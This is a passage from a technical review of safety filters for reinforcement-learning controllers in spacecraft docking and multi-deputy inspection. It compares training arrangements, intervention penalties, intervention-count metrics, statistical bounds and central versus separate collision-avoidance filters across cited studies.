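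The optimization filters give clearer evidence that policies come to depend on the filter. In two dimensions, for policies trained with the explicit version and an intervention penalty, switching off the filter reduced success only from 93% to 80%, but the average score fell from 1.8 to −15.3 because the deputy exceeded the speed limit as it approached. In the same part of the study, policies trained with a violation penalty and no filter scored 1.7 when tested without a filter. An intervention penalty of 0.001 is probably too small to prevent dependence, since 200 interventions cancel only a fifth of the docking bonus.

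The three-dimensional policies trained with a penalty may have become independent because the filter failed to prevent speeding during training. With the implicit switching filter on, policies trained without a penalty scored 2.0 in two dimensions but −33 in three. Interventions account for less than one point of that, so the deputy must have been speeding. The study lists the speeding penalty as part of the reward for all arrangements with penalties, so the three-dimensional policies trained with penalties probably received it too. In two dimensions, the filter prevented speeding, which left only the much smaller intervention penalty of 0.001.

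Chance also has a large effect. The researchers trained a new batch of ten policies with the violation penalty for each of the four filters, although they used no filter during that training. In two dimensions, the four batches, run alone, docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. A difference of 20 percentage points between two arrangements could therefore be luck, but a drop from 92% to 34% is much harder to explain that way. The standard deviations printed beside the success rates add no information, because each run either succeeds or fails and the standard deviation therefore follows directly from the average. It can't show whether a few policies failed every time or all of them failed sometimes.

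### Rewards mattered more than safe exploration

The researchers found that the explicit switching filter was the best one to train with. They think this is because it steps in at the last moment, which lets the policy explore more freely than an optimization filter does. The next table shows how PPO policies from that part of the study performed with the filter off:

| Training | 2D success | 2D score | 3D success | 3D score |
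|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.47 | −19.6 | 0.23 | −23.7 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 0.68 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| Filter | 0.83 | −18.3 | 0.55 | −21.8 |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 0.89 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 2.1 |

In three dimensions, the violation penalty alone raised success from 23% to 89%, while the filter alone raised it to 55%. In two dimensions, the filter alone produced more dockings than the penalty alone, but those policies still exceeded the speed limit. Adding a filter when the reward already included a penalty brought a smaller gain, which in three dimensions was well within the variation between batches.

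Hamilton and colleagues therefore ranked training with a violation penalty and no filter first overall. They recommended training with the filter and an intervention penalty when training itself has to be safe, as on real hardware.

### Why learning from the corrected command failed

Storing the filter's command failed almost completely with PPO, though it seems a sensible way to show the policy what it should have done. In docking, policies trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of runs, even with the filter on. On the pendulum, without the filter, they lasted an average of 65 of the 200 steps.

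PPO treats every stored action as the policy's own, and makes that action less likely if the result is worse than predicted. If such an action was the filter's braking, the update moves the policy away from braking and towards the unsafe request that caused the intervention. This probably explains why some of these policies ended up requesting thrusts so large that the filter's corrections averaged up to 19 times the thrusters' limit. The researchers offer a different explanation, that repeated interventions near the boundary kept the policy from exploring alternatives.

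Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) state in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an on-policy algorithm such as PPO must store the requested action, while an off-policy algorithm can store either the requested or the corrected action because it can learn from the filter's corrections as expert examples. The pendulum results fit this rule, since SAC policies trained on corrected actions kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with or without the filter.

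### PPO or SAC

In the 2022 study, the researchers concluded that PPO gains more than SAC from training with a filter. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC docked in at most 11% of runs in any configuration, with or without a filter. The researchers note that the rewards had been chosen for PPO.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Learning When to Act*. Their policies choose both a command and how long to hold it, while a switching filter guards against instability. On a pendulum, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the filter. Its best average interval was about 0.09 s, compared with 0.40 s for a deep Q-network, an off-policy algorithm. SAC also worked well.

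The researchers attribute this to their penalties, which were rare but very large (100 for an intervention and 1,000 for a failure). An off-policy algorithm can store such events and learn from them repeatedly, but PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Which algorithm works better therefore seems to depend on the reward as much as on the filter.

### The inspection study with position and attitude control

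In their 2024 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues trained PPO policies to control both the deputy's motion and its orientation. They trained ten seeds with the filter and ten without, each for five million steps. The optimization filter ran more often than the policy. The algorithm stored the requested action, and the reward had no penalty for interventions.

The filter helped most at the start. Untrained policies without it soon crashed, flew too far away or ran out of power, so their episodes were short and they inspected few points. With the filter, even early policies stayed near the chief and inspected almost everything. By the end of training, both groups could finish the task:

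| Average per inspection | Trained and tested without filter | Trained and tested with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score (0.95 needed) | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Time | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Delta-v | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Timesteps that break a limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Total reward | 2.15 | 2.02 |

The filtered policies used 46% more delta-v. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the extra manoeuvres needed to avoid unsafe states. The reward also gave little incentive to save fuel, since an extra 5 m/s of delta-v reduced the total of about 2 by only 0.1.

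The researchers tested each policy only in the condition in which it had trained, so the study does not measure how much the policies trained with the filter depend on it. It also cannot show whether the extra fuel use comes from what the policies learned or from the filter's corrections during the test. Testing the unfiltered policies with the filter on, and the filtered ones with it off, would answer both questions.

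The comparison of violations is also limited because most of the unfiltered policies' violations were of the speed limit, and their reward never penalized speeding. The study did not include policies trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty, the arrangement that had come first in 2022.

### Matching the policy to its filter

Later research has mostly assumed that the filter stays on and looked for ways to get the best performance with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training through an ideal filter does not reduce performance in the long run. An ideal filter blocks every unsafe command and passes every safe one unchanged. It would therefore leave the best safe policy's commands unchanged, and no filtered policy could do better, because every command the filter lets through is safe.

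Real filters, including AFRL's optimization filters, are more restrictive. A test in Zhang, Singh and colleagues' *FAITH* (2026) shows how this can lower a policy's score. A simulated vehicle with limited acceleration moves along a line and must stay within a boundary, but its reward grows as it gets closer to a point outside. PPO reached the best possible score, −219.4, when it trained through an exact filter, but only −241.4 when it trained through a cautious filter based on a simpler model of the vehicle.

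*FAITH* trains a neural network as the filter and a second network as the policy. The policy's reward has no safety term, so it learns about safety only through the filter's effect on its actions. To find out how much this helps, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies that did not adapt to the filter, then added it for the test:

| Task | Score when trained through the filter | Score when not |
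|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a line | −220.6 | −230.5 |
| Simulated car | 19.2 | 9.0 |

Training through the filter also raised the share of safe runs, from about 98% to 100% in both tasks. On a simulated humanoid robot, the full system stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered score.

The results for the two simple tasks come from three seeds per method, and none of the tasks involves a spacecraft. The learned filter has no formal guarantee, and the researchers never tested a policy with its filter removed. Still, *FAITH* makes the comparison missing from the 2024 inspection study, and it suggests that a policy trained without a filter can perform much worse when engineers add one later.

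*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots in competitive games. It uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that policies learn to avoid unnecessary interventions.

### How large the penalty should be

The 2022 study used one size of intervention penalty and left the effect of other sizes for future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this with PPO on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight path extending slightly beyond its permitted area. Their penalty was a weight multiplied by the square of the correction, so small corrections cost little and large ones a lot. They trained five policies per setting and tested them from 100 starting states. The highest possible score was 250:

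| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |

Policies trained with small penalty weights performed well with the filter but were almost useless without it. At a weight of 10, removing the filter no longer lowered the average score, and the filtered score was less than 2% below the best. A weight of 100 made the policies too cautious. The score measures only how closely the drone follows the path, so the 222 in the last row comes partly from flying outside the permitted area. Without the filter, policies from every setting broke some limits, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations.

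The filter also made training safer. Only about 0.2% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% without the filter. In one comparison, policies trained with the filter needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200, but each step took five times as long because this type of filter plans many steps ahead. A filter based on barrier functions could be much faster.

In flights with a real drone, all with the filter on, policies trained with neither a filter nor a violation penalty scored 264 out of 375. Policies trained with only the penalty scored 312, and those from the best filtered training scored 316. Most of the improvement therefore came from the penalty, which agrees with the 2022 docking results.

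A penalty alone can still leave many violations. Haroon and colleagues replaced their filter with a penalty that grew when the policy broke the limit. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, this policy broke the limit up to 35% of the time. On a more complex three-dimensional quadrotor, where they used SAC, the same approach produced no violations.

Some researchers want policies that can work without a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot with both a filter and a safety reward, then removed the filter because a humanoid has noisy sensors and little spare computing power. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Removing the filter from a spacecraft would also remove the guarantee it provides, but the same training could make the policy safer if the filter fails.

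### Choosing an arrangement

None of these studies settles which arrangement is best for a particular spacecraft, but together they support the following procedure:

1. **Start with the reward.** Train policies with a violation penalty and no filter. This is cheap in simulation, and it gives the filtered policies a fair standard to beat. If training has to take place on real hardware, skip this step and use the filter from the beginning.
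2. **Train a second group through the filter that will fly.** Use the same limits, timing and settings as in flight, and start every episode from a state that the filter can keep safe. With PPO, store the requested action.
3. **Penalize the size of each correction.** Try several weights, each ten times the last, because the right weight depends on the rest of the reward.
4. **Test every policy with the filter on and off.** Use at least ten seeds per setting and the same starting states for both groups. Record success, violations and delta-v separately, since a deputy can dock reliably while speeding or wasting fuel.
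5. **Choose for flight with the filter, but limit the damage if it fails.** Among the policies that do well with the filter, reject any that would quickly endanger the chief without it. If two perform about equally well, take the less dependent one. If every filtered policy is too dependent, increase the penalty or fly the best policy from the first group with the filter added.

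## Judging a policy by how often the filter intervenes

A filter can log every command it changes, so researchers can easily count its interventions. The 880-policy study by Hamilton and colleagues shows that this count depends on the filter as much as on the policy, so a low count can be a misleading sign of the policy's safety.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the number of interventions per episode, but this number depends on how large a change must be to count as an intervention. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts only corrections above a threshold. The threshold matters a great deal for optimization filters because many of their corrections are tiny.

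Suppose a deputy coasts straight towards the chief at 0.2 m/s, from 100 m to 20 m, staying below the 2023 inspection study's speed limit throughout. An optimization filter checks each one-second step of this flight without acting. If the filter's constant k, which sets how early it acts, is 0.01 per second, it approves all 400 steps. If k is 0.001 per second, it would brake at every step, but always with less than 0.005 N. The number of interventions therefore depends on k, and also on how large a correction must be to count, since a threshold of 0.01 N would reduce the 400 to zero.

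Three other measures help to interpret the count:

- **Share of steps:** the number of interventions divided by the length of the episode.
- **Size of correction:** the difference between the requested and the actual thrust, averaged over the interventions or added up over the episode.
- **Unfiltered violations:** the number of steps at which the deputy breaks a limit when the filter is off.

The number of interventions per episode and the share of steps with an intervention can rank policies differently. In two-dimensional docking, the explicit switching filter intervened 269 times per episode for PPO policies trained without a filter or a penalty, and 242 times for those trained with the filter. But the policies trained with the filter had shorter episodes, so the filter intervened on a larger share of their steps (69% against 60%).

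Hamilton and colleagues report the average correction without defining it. Their figures are consistent with an average per intervention, in newtons, with episodes that had no interventions counted as zero. Reversing full thrust along one axis would then be a correction of 2 N.

Some researchers use the total correction to compare filters. In a collision-avoidance problem, *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) reduced it by about half over 100 test cases, using a filter that takes later corrections into account. The improvement came from the filter, so the total correction, like the number of interventions, depends on the filter as well as the policy.

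### Similar policies behind different filters

Hamilton and colleagues trained 80 PPO docking policies in the same way, with a violation penalty and no filter. They tested them in batches of ten, each with a different combination of filter and task:

| Filter | 2D: interventions per episode | 2D: violations with filter off | 3D: interventions per episode | 3D: violations with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
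| Explicit switching | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Explicit optimization | 135 | 1.2 | 62 | 1.3 |
| Implicit switching | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Implicit optimization | 138 | 1.0 | 724 | 1.3 |

With the filter off, all eight batches behaved much the same, breaking a limit at about one step per episode of 700 steps or more. With the filter on, the number of interventions ranged from 0 to 724. In two dimensions, the optimization filters intervened more because they act earlier. They changed about 18% of the commands, by 0.24 N on average, but the changes hardly affected how often the policies docked.

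In three dimensions, the implicit optimization filter intervened at every step and cut the success rate from 80% to 3%. The filter was almost certainly faulty, because three other groups of policies, which had trained with it in different ways, all had exactly the same average score, episode length and success rate when tested with it. That would happen if the filter's output didn't depend on the actions the policy chose. With the filter off, none of these policies ever docked, probably because their actions had no effect during training.

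Kim and colleagues make a more controlled comparison by pairing the same conventional controller with each of three filters that rely on a backup. In their first test, a robot must get past a moving obstacle that fills a hallway, and it can hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives along a clear lane with an obstacle in the next lane.

| Filter | Hallway: steps with intervention | Reached the goal | Road: steps with intervention | Reached the goal |
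|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit optimization | 71% | no | 39% | yes |
| Implicit switching | 45% | no | 32% | yes |
| Gatekeeper | 12% | yes | 0% | yes |

On the road, the gatekeeper filter found the controller's own plan safe throughout, so the other two filters intervened unnecessarily. They had tested whether the car could change lanes safely, although it did not need to change lanes. These figures are averages over only five trials per test, but the differences are large.

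### Policies that lean on the filter

Some policies draw many interventions because they really are unsafe. The next table compares five groups of PPO policies in two-dimensional docking:

| Training | Filter in the test | Interventions per episode | Share of steps | Average correction | Violations with filter off | Success, filter on and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation penalty, no filter | Explicit optimization | 135 | 17% | 0.24 N | 1.2 | 68%, 69% |
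| Violation penalty, no filter | Implicit optimization | 138 | 18% | 0.24 N | 1.0 | 78%, 76% |
| Filter, no penalty | Implicit switching | 137 | 28% | 2.2 N | 148 | 92%, 34% |
| Filter, no penalty | Explicit switching | 242 | 69% | 0.94 N | 155 | 85%, 83% |
| Filter, intervention penalty | Explicit optimization | 199 | 39% | 0.27 N | 153 | 93%, 80% |

The second and third groups have almost the same intervention count, but with the filter off, one broke a limit about once per episode and the other 148 times. The size of the correction separates these two groups, but it is not a reliable measure in general. The average correction in the last group is only slightly larger than in the first, yet without the filter the last group broke a limit 153 times per episode. A small correction can matter if the policy relies on it for many steps in a row. An excess of 0.27 N, left uncorrected for ten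 seconds, adds 0.2 m/s to the deputy's speed, as much as the docking limit.

Success rates are also an incomplete measure of a policy. The fourth group docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but exceeded the speed limit at two thirds of its steps.

With the filter on, that group still scored −22.5, mostly because of speeding penalties. This score is consistent with the deputy being just above the limit at nearly every intervention. The score with the filter off implies that the deputy exceeded the limit by about 0.3 m/s at each violation. The filter therefore greatly reduced the speeding but did not end it, which isn't clear from either the score or the count.

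### Why a low count is weak evidence of safety

A filter may intervene rarely because it misses violations. In three-dimensional docking, the two switching filters never intervened in 1,000 episodes each with the policies trained on a violation penalty. The same policies broke a limit 0.9 times per episode with the filters off. Since the filters never acted, they could not have changed the flights, so similar violations almost certainly occurred with them on.

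The intervention count can also be low because the filter is effective. The implicit switching filter intervened only 40 times per episode on SAC policies trained in two dimensions without a filter or a penalty, but those policies broke a limit on 312 steps when run without the filter. The backup controller brakes hard, so the deputy needs many steps to reach the limit again.

A policy can also avoid interventions by achieving very little. In three dimensions, the same type of filter intervened 0.1 times per episode for SAC policies trained with a violation penalty, but those policies docked in one episode out of 1,000.

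Sometimes a policy rarely triggers the filter because the test is too easy. Haroon and colleagues use the share of steps with an active filter as one of their main measures of performance and robustness. Their policy for balancing a pole on a cart triggered the filter on 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but on 13.9% when the system's mass was 30% lower. The filter kept every episode safe, so the higher share was a useful sign that the policy could not handle the new conditions alone.

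Haroon and colleagues' policy for a three-dimensional quadrotor never triggered the filter, even when they disturbed the vehicle's thrust. But the disturbances affected altitude and the filter monitors tilt, so the test was very unlikely to trigger it. The mathematical guarantee for the backup controller also does not hold for this vehicle at the chosen timestep, and because the filter never intervened, the test gives no evidence that the backup would have worked. Haroon and colleagues describe the absence of interventions as a property of the policy under the tested conditions, not a formal guarantee.

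### When corrections fall but violations rise

A policy that learns to avoid corrections does not necessarily become safer. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) studies this with controllers for heating buildings. Each command passes through a barrier-function filter and then a guard that keeps it close to commands in past data. At every step, Wang predicts how far the temperature would go outside its limits under the requested command and under the one applied.

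Wang is concerned that a filter can hide an unsafe policy by repairing its commands. One simple rule-based controller fits this description, with an average predicted violation of 0.74 for the requested commands and 0.30 for the applied ones. For all six learned controllers, however, the two protective layers together made the predicted violation larger for the applied commands than for the requested ones.

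Wang also trained controllers with a penalty on corrections by the barrier filter. For the larger conventional neural network, the results were:

| | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total correction | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Predicted violation, requested command | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Predicted violation, applied command | 0.050 | 0.159 |

The total correction fell by 61%, but the violation under the applied commands tripled. Most of the reduction came from the guard, which had previously made 85% of the corrections. A spacecraft with several filters in sequence should therefore log each filter's corrections separately. Wang's test with protection off removed only the guard, so it does not show how the controllers would perform entirely on their own.

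### Comparing flights with the filter on and off

An intervention changes where the deputy goes next, and therefore which commands the policy requests later. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this effect in robots trained on human demonstrations, where a filter can push the robot into situations the demonstrations did not cover. The effect also appeared in AFRL's *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), which used drones in place of spacecraft. The filter often intervened to enforce speed limits on a learned policy, which made the deputy circle slightly closer to the chief.

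Interventions with the filter on and violations with it off come from different flights, so subtracting one count from the other has no clear meaning. A better method is to fly each starting state twice, once with the filter and once without, and compare the outcomes. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) does this for robot policies that follow written instructions. In one test of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe episodes unsafe. The overall safety rate rose from 40% to 63%, but that change alone would not reveal that the filter had made some safe episodes unsafe.

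A third flight, in which the filter checks every command but does not act, shows which violations the filter would have caught and how many harmless commands it would have changed. Several filters can check the same flight, so differences between filters can be told apart from differences between policies. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* uses a run of this kind as the baseline for one of its benchmarks. Hamilton and colleagues gave each filter its own batch of policies, so their data cannot be used to compare filters on a single policy.

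Researchers comparing filters need to make sure that one is not safer merely because it intervenes more. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which tests cruise-control policies for cars, uses identical starts and random seeds. For one comparison, it keeps only pairs of settings whose intervention rates differ by at most half a percentage point and whose corrections differ in size by at most 10%. This leaves 40 of the 48 pairs.

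### Separating the limits

A total count treats all limits as equally important. In the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues, the total of 4.7% for the unfiltered policies breaks down like this:

| Limit | Share of timesteps in violation |
|---|---|
| Speed limit that depends on distance | 4.24% |
| Passive safety | 0.99% |
| Sensor too close to the Sun | 0.50% |
| Distance from the chief | 0.14% |
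| Outer boundary | 0.003% |

The rows add up to more than the total because the deputy sometimes broke several limits at once. A policy that halved its speeding but came too close to the chief twice as often would probably look much better overall.

The study gives no matching figures for interventions, but an optimization filter can log which constraints restricted the thrust at each step, and an implicit switching filter can log which limit the simulated path would have broken first. A policy that often triggers the collision rule needs more training. If nearly all the interventions come from the speed limit, the designers could also consider whether that limit is stricter than necessary.

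### How many quiet episodes are enough

A policy that goes through a test without any interventions may still need the filter occasionally. If the true share of episodes with an intervention is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 - p)^N = 0.05      so      p ≈ 3/N
```

The last column of this table shows the simulated flight time, based on the average inspection of 3,031 s by the unfiltered policies of Dunlap and colleagues:

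| To show that interventions occur in fewer than | Quiet episodes needed | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes | 29 | 1 day |
| 1% | 299 | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 105 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.9 years |

If one episode contains an intervention, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 474 episodes instead of 299.

In the 3/N bound, N has to be the number of episodes flown by the policy that will be deployed, because successive steps of one flight are closely related and other policies may behave differently. If ten policies each complete 100 episodes without an intervention, the bound is 0.3% on their average intervention rate but 3% on the rate of any one policy. Dunlap and colleagues' ten policies shared starting states, which makes the comparison fairer but means that their 1,000 episodes cover only 100 starting states. The cruise-control study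 allows for this by grouping results from the same starting state when it calculates confidence intervals.

The bound also assumes that the filter intervenes when it should. In three-dimensional docking, the switching filters did not intervene in any of 1,000 episodes, which puts the intervention rate below 0.3%, but the policies broke a limit about once per episode. Engineers should therefore first test the filter with a deliberately unsafe controller. Dunlap and colleagues did this with a conventional controller designed to push the deputy towards its limits, and the filter enforced every limit for 2,000 s.

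To bound the accident rate, engineers need a reliable bound on interventions and also need to know how often the filter fails when the policy needs it. McQuinn and colleagues' attitude filter failed 1.7% of the time from random safe states. If a filter failed at that rate and the policy needed it in 1% of episodes, about one episode in 6,000 would end in a violation. But a well-trained policy may need the filter mainly in unusual states where the spacecraft is close to several limits at once, and the filter could fail much more often in those states.

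## Protecting several inspectors at once

Several deputies can share an inspection, but each becomes a moving obstacle for the others. Whether two deputies satisfy a shared limit depends on the commands of both, so a filter that controls only one must assume something about what the other will do.

In their 2023 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues set three rules for every pair of deputies:

- They must stay at least 10 m apart.
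- They must also stay 10 m apart if both coast for the next 500 s.
- If either turned its camera towards the other, the Sun must not be in view.

Five deputies form ten pairs, so these rules add 30 limits to the 40 that apply to the deputies individually. Ten deputies would form 45 pairs, which would add 135 limits.

### How much room two deputies need to stop

If two deputies approach each other at a closing speed v and both brake at a rate a, the closing speed falls twice as fast as when only one brakes:

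```
one brakes:    stopping distance = v² / (2a)
both brake:    stopping distance = v² / (2 × 2a) = v² / (4a)

distance - 10 m  ≥  v² / (4a)
v                ≤  sqrt( 4a (distance - 10 m) )
```

Dunlap and colleagues use this limit, with its factor of 4, and explain that both deputies can slow down. They built on a study of filters for several spacecraft, *Guaranteeing Safety via Active-Set Invariance Filters* (Hibbard, Topcu and Hobbs, 2022). Parikh, van Wijk and Majji (2025) reach the same formula in *Safe Multi-Agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions* by doubling the braking force of one spacecraft.

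Suppose two deputies fly straight at each other at 0.4 m/s each, so they close at 0.8 m/s. With the 2023 study's braking rate of 0.078 m/s², they need 2.1 m to stop if both brake and 4.1 m if only one does. If the filter leaves only 2.1 m for braking and one deputy fails to brake, they are still closing at 0.57 m/s when they cross the 10 m limit.

Replacing the 4 with a 2 would cover a neighbour that coasts, and would need only 2 m of extra room in this example. It would not cover a neighbour that accelerates towards the deputy, because the neighbour's thrust could cancel all the braking.

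### One central filter or one on each deputy

A central filter receives the state and requested thrust of every deputy and solves one quadratic program for the whole team. For five deputies, it chooses 15 thrusts at once, so it can make one deputy give way when another has no room.

With separate filters, each deputy solves a smaller problem for its own three thrusts. In the 2023 study, each filter receives the other deputies' positions and velocities but not their commands. *Stability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Inspection* (Lei, Lippay and colleagues, 2025) includes the neighbour's acceleration in the limit. This avoids assuming that the neighbour will brake, but the neighbour's acceleration can change a moment later.

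Dunlap and colleagues first tested both arrangements with a conventional controller designed to break the limits. It drove five deputies towards the chief for 1,000 s, then outwards past the boundary for 2,000 s. Both arrangements kept every deputy within all the limits, though each was tested in only one run.

### The test with 2,000 starts

They then simulated five deputies for 500 s from each of 2,000 sets of starting conditions. They replaced any set that already broke a limit, and used the same sets for both arrangements. The primary controller requested no thrust, so the deputies coasted unless a filter intervened. A run counted as a failure if any deputy broke a limit or a filter found no solution.

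| Arrangement | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| Central filter | 100% |
| Separate filters | 90.95% |
| Separate filters, without the rule about the Sun and other deputies | 100% |

All 181 failures with separate filters came from the rule against having the Sun in view when looking at another deputy. The rule relies on a deputy being able to accelerate at the full rate to stay out of the forbidden region. A deputy caught between several neighbours may need to accelerate in different directions at once, and the other deputies' filters don't take this into account. The central filter does, and can move the other deputies instead.

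With a 60° field of view, this rule forbids about 13% of the possible directions for the line between two deputies, no matter how far apart they are. The separation rule matters only when they are close. If the starting positions covered most of the 1,000 m work area, many pairs would never have come near each other, so the test may have tested the separation rule very little.

Dropping the Sun rule was reasonable in this simulation because the deputies' cameras always pointed at the chief. If the deputies need to inspect one another, designers can change how early the limit takes effect or relax it with a slack variable.

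With no failures in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the central filter's failure rate is about 0.15%. This bound applies only to starting conditions drawn in the same way and to 500 s flights in which nothing pushes the deputies towards their limits. No learned policy flew the deputies in these runs, and one could make close encounters much more common.

### When the filter has only estimated positions

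Parikh and colleagues tested limits between spacecraft with realistic navigation errors, also without a learned policy. In their concept, a mothership releases small cube-shaped modules that attach themselves to a tumbling satellite and slow its rotation. Two modules must move to new places on the satellite at the same time.

The filter enlarges each module's safety radius according to the uncertainty in its estimated position. Twelve of 500 simulated runs broke at least one limit. Some of these violations may not have been collisions, because the limits treat each cube-shaped module as a larger sphere. But the researchers acknowledge that enforcing the limits on estimated positions removes the formal guarantee.

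They also compared barrier functions with a method that predicts collisions from the shapes of the objects. When two modules had to cross paths, the shape-based method left them stuck facing each other for a while. Barrier functions avoided this and used 38% less thrust in total. But barrier functions made unnecessarily large corrections near the tumbling satellite, so the final design uses barrier functions only when the modules are about to hit each other.

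### A policy for any number of deputies

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so if it receives the position of every other deputy, engineers have to train a new network whenever the team changes size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* avoids this by dividing the space around each deputy into 8 or 100 regions. For each region, the network receives either the number of deputies in it or the distance to the nearest one.

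These two choices give four designs. The researchers trained ten policies for each design, with three deputies sharing each policy, and tested them with one to five deputies. They also trained policies that received no information about the other deputies, and policies for a deputy working alone.

Every design completed every inspection with three or more deputies, but none did with only one. Even the policies trained to work alone succeeded only about 90% of the time. The best design used 100 regions and distances. Its total delta-v stayed low as the team grew from two to five deputies, while most other designs used more.

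Even the policies with no information about other deputies succeeded every time in teams of three or more. A collision would have counted as a failure, so none of these deputies collided. This was probably due in large part to the filter, which was on throughout training, had access to every position and velocity, and could relax every limit except those against collisions.

The distance designs divide each distance by 800 m and use zero for an empty region, so a deputy 10 m away appears as 0.0125, almost the same as no deputy at all. This could make it hard for a policy to learn to keep clear by itself, and the filter may hide that weakness. The study reports success, reward, delta-v, torque and time, but not interventions or violations, so it doesn't show how much the policies depend on the filter.

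### Waypoint policies and crossing paths

Another group of policies splits the task between a high-level planner, which chooses each deputy's next viewpoint, and a low-level controller, which flies the deputy there. This simplifies the planner's task, but Aurand, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Autonomous Inspection Regimes* that a fixed set of waypoints can lead to inefficient routes.

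Hobbs and colleagues, in their account of the STARS programme, describe policies for three deputies visiting 20 fixed points. If two waypoints were less than 250 m apart and the deputies' paths were likely to cross, a collision was "effectively guaranteed". The team found a trade-off between path length and how well the policies learned to avoid collisions.

The programme then moved on to tumbling targets. In *Exposure-Based Multi-Agent Inspection of a Tumbling Target Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aurand, Cutlip and colleagues (2023) placed 20 viewpoints on a sphere of 200 m radius around a model of NASA's Aura satellite. The viewpoints stay still in Hill's frame while the satellite turns, so a deputy can sometimes wait for a new side to come into view. Three deputies inspected more than 90% of the visible surface.

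To keep training simple, the researchers set no hard limit on collisions or fuel. Neighbouring viewpoints on this sphere are about 150 m apart, well within the range at which the earlier policies had trouble. The high coverage is therefore no evidence that the deputies would stay clear of one another.

Lei and colleagues added a filter to a waypoint policy for three deputies. The filter keeps them 50 m apart and below 3 m/s, but allows slack on every limit, including separation. Without the filter, the deputies visited all 20 points in each of 50 simulated runs, taking 1,106 s on average. With the filter and a more realistic orbit model, they again visited every point, but took 1,720 s and inspected some points more than once.

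The second figure comes from a single run that changed several things at once, but the speed limit probably explains much of the delay, since the unfiltered deputies had averaged about 3.2 m/s. Together they had used 383 m/s of delta-v, more than six times the combined budget of three deputies in the 2023 study. Neither part of the policy had learned to save fuel. In another run, with a drone in place of one deputy, the separation limit never became active.

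*Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection* (2026) suggests replacing its learned policies for low-level flying with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The high-level planner would still be a neural network, but the controller responsible for avoiding collisions would be easier to analyse.

### Letting one deputy manoeuvre at a time

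In Stephenson and Schaub's method, the deputies coast between short burns, and only one chooses a new burn at a time. The filter can therefore assume that the others will keep coasting, rather than guess their next commands. It checks the new path against every other deputy and the chief.

This depends on the deputies taking turns. If two fired their thrusters at the same time, each deputy's filter would check that deputy's new path against the other's old one, and the two new paths could still meet.

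They tested two kinds of policy with two deputies, in 1,000 runs per row:

| Policy and filter | Collisions | Success | Time in revolutions | Total delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone, no filter | 15.0% | 84.9% | 1.74 | 4.70 m/s |
| Trained alone, with filter | 0 | 99.9% | 1.83 | 5.19 m/s |
| Trained together, no filter | 3.6% | 96.3% | 2.37 | 3.61 m/s |
| Trained together, with filter | 0 | 93.3% | 2.97 | 4.18 m/s |

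The policy trained alone often sent both deputies along nearly the same path to the best-lit side, which explains the high collision rate. Policies trained together spread the deputies out more. With these policies, the filter prevented every collision, but 6.8% of runs then timed out, so the overall success rate fell.

The pair trained together was slower and used more fuel than a single deputy with the same kind of filter, which had needed 2.42 revolutions and 2.93 m/s. Stephenson and Schaub conclude that a second inspector brings little benefit for a simple, sphere-like target, but that policies trained together are probably necessary for something as complex as a space station.

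### When a deputy loses contact

All these filters need information about the other deputies. Stephenson and Schaub assume the deputies can communicate freely, and Lei and colleagues assume the relative positions and velocities are known.

Losing contact is most serious with a central filter, because the deputy can no longer send its request or receive a safe command. It would need its own backup filter. A separate filter can keep using a neighbour's last known state, but that state soon becomes outdated. A neighbour moving at 0.4 m/s could be anywhere within 24 m of its last known position after one minute, and within 120 m after five.

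Lost data can also affect the policy. With the region-based observations, a neighbour whose data stop arriving could look the same as an empty region. Aurand and colleagues chose not to give their policies a shared record of which points the team had inspected. They reasoned that if the record were lost or corrupted, the deputies would probably lose direction unless they had been trained on such failures. Their deputies share only position and velocity, so none has an exact record of what the others have inspected.

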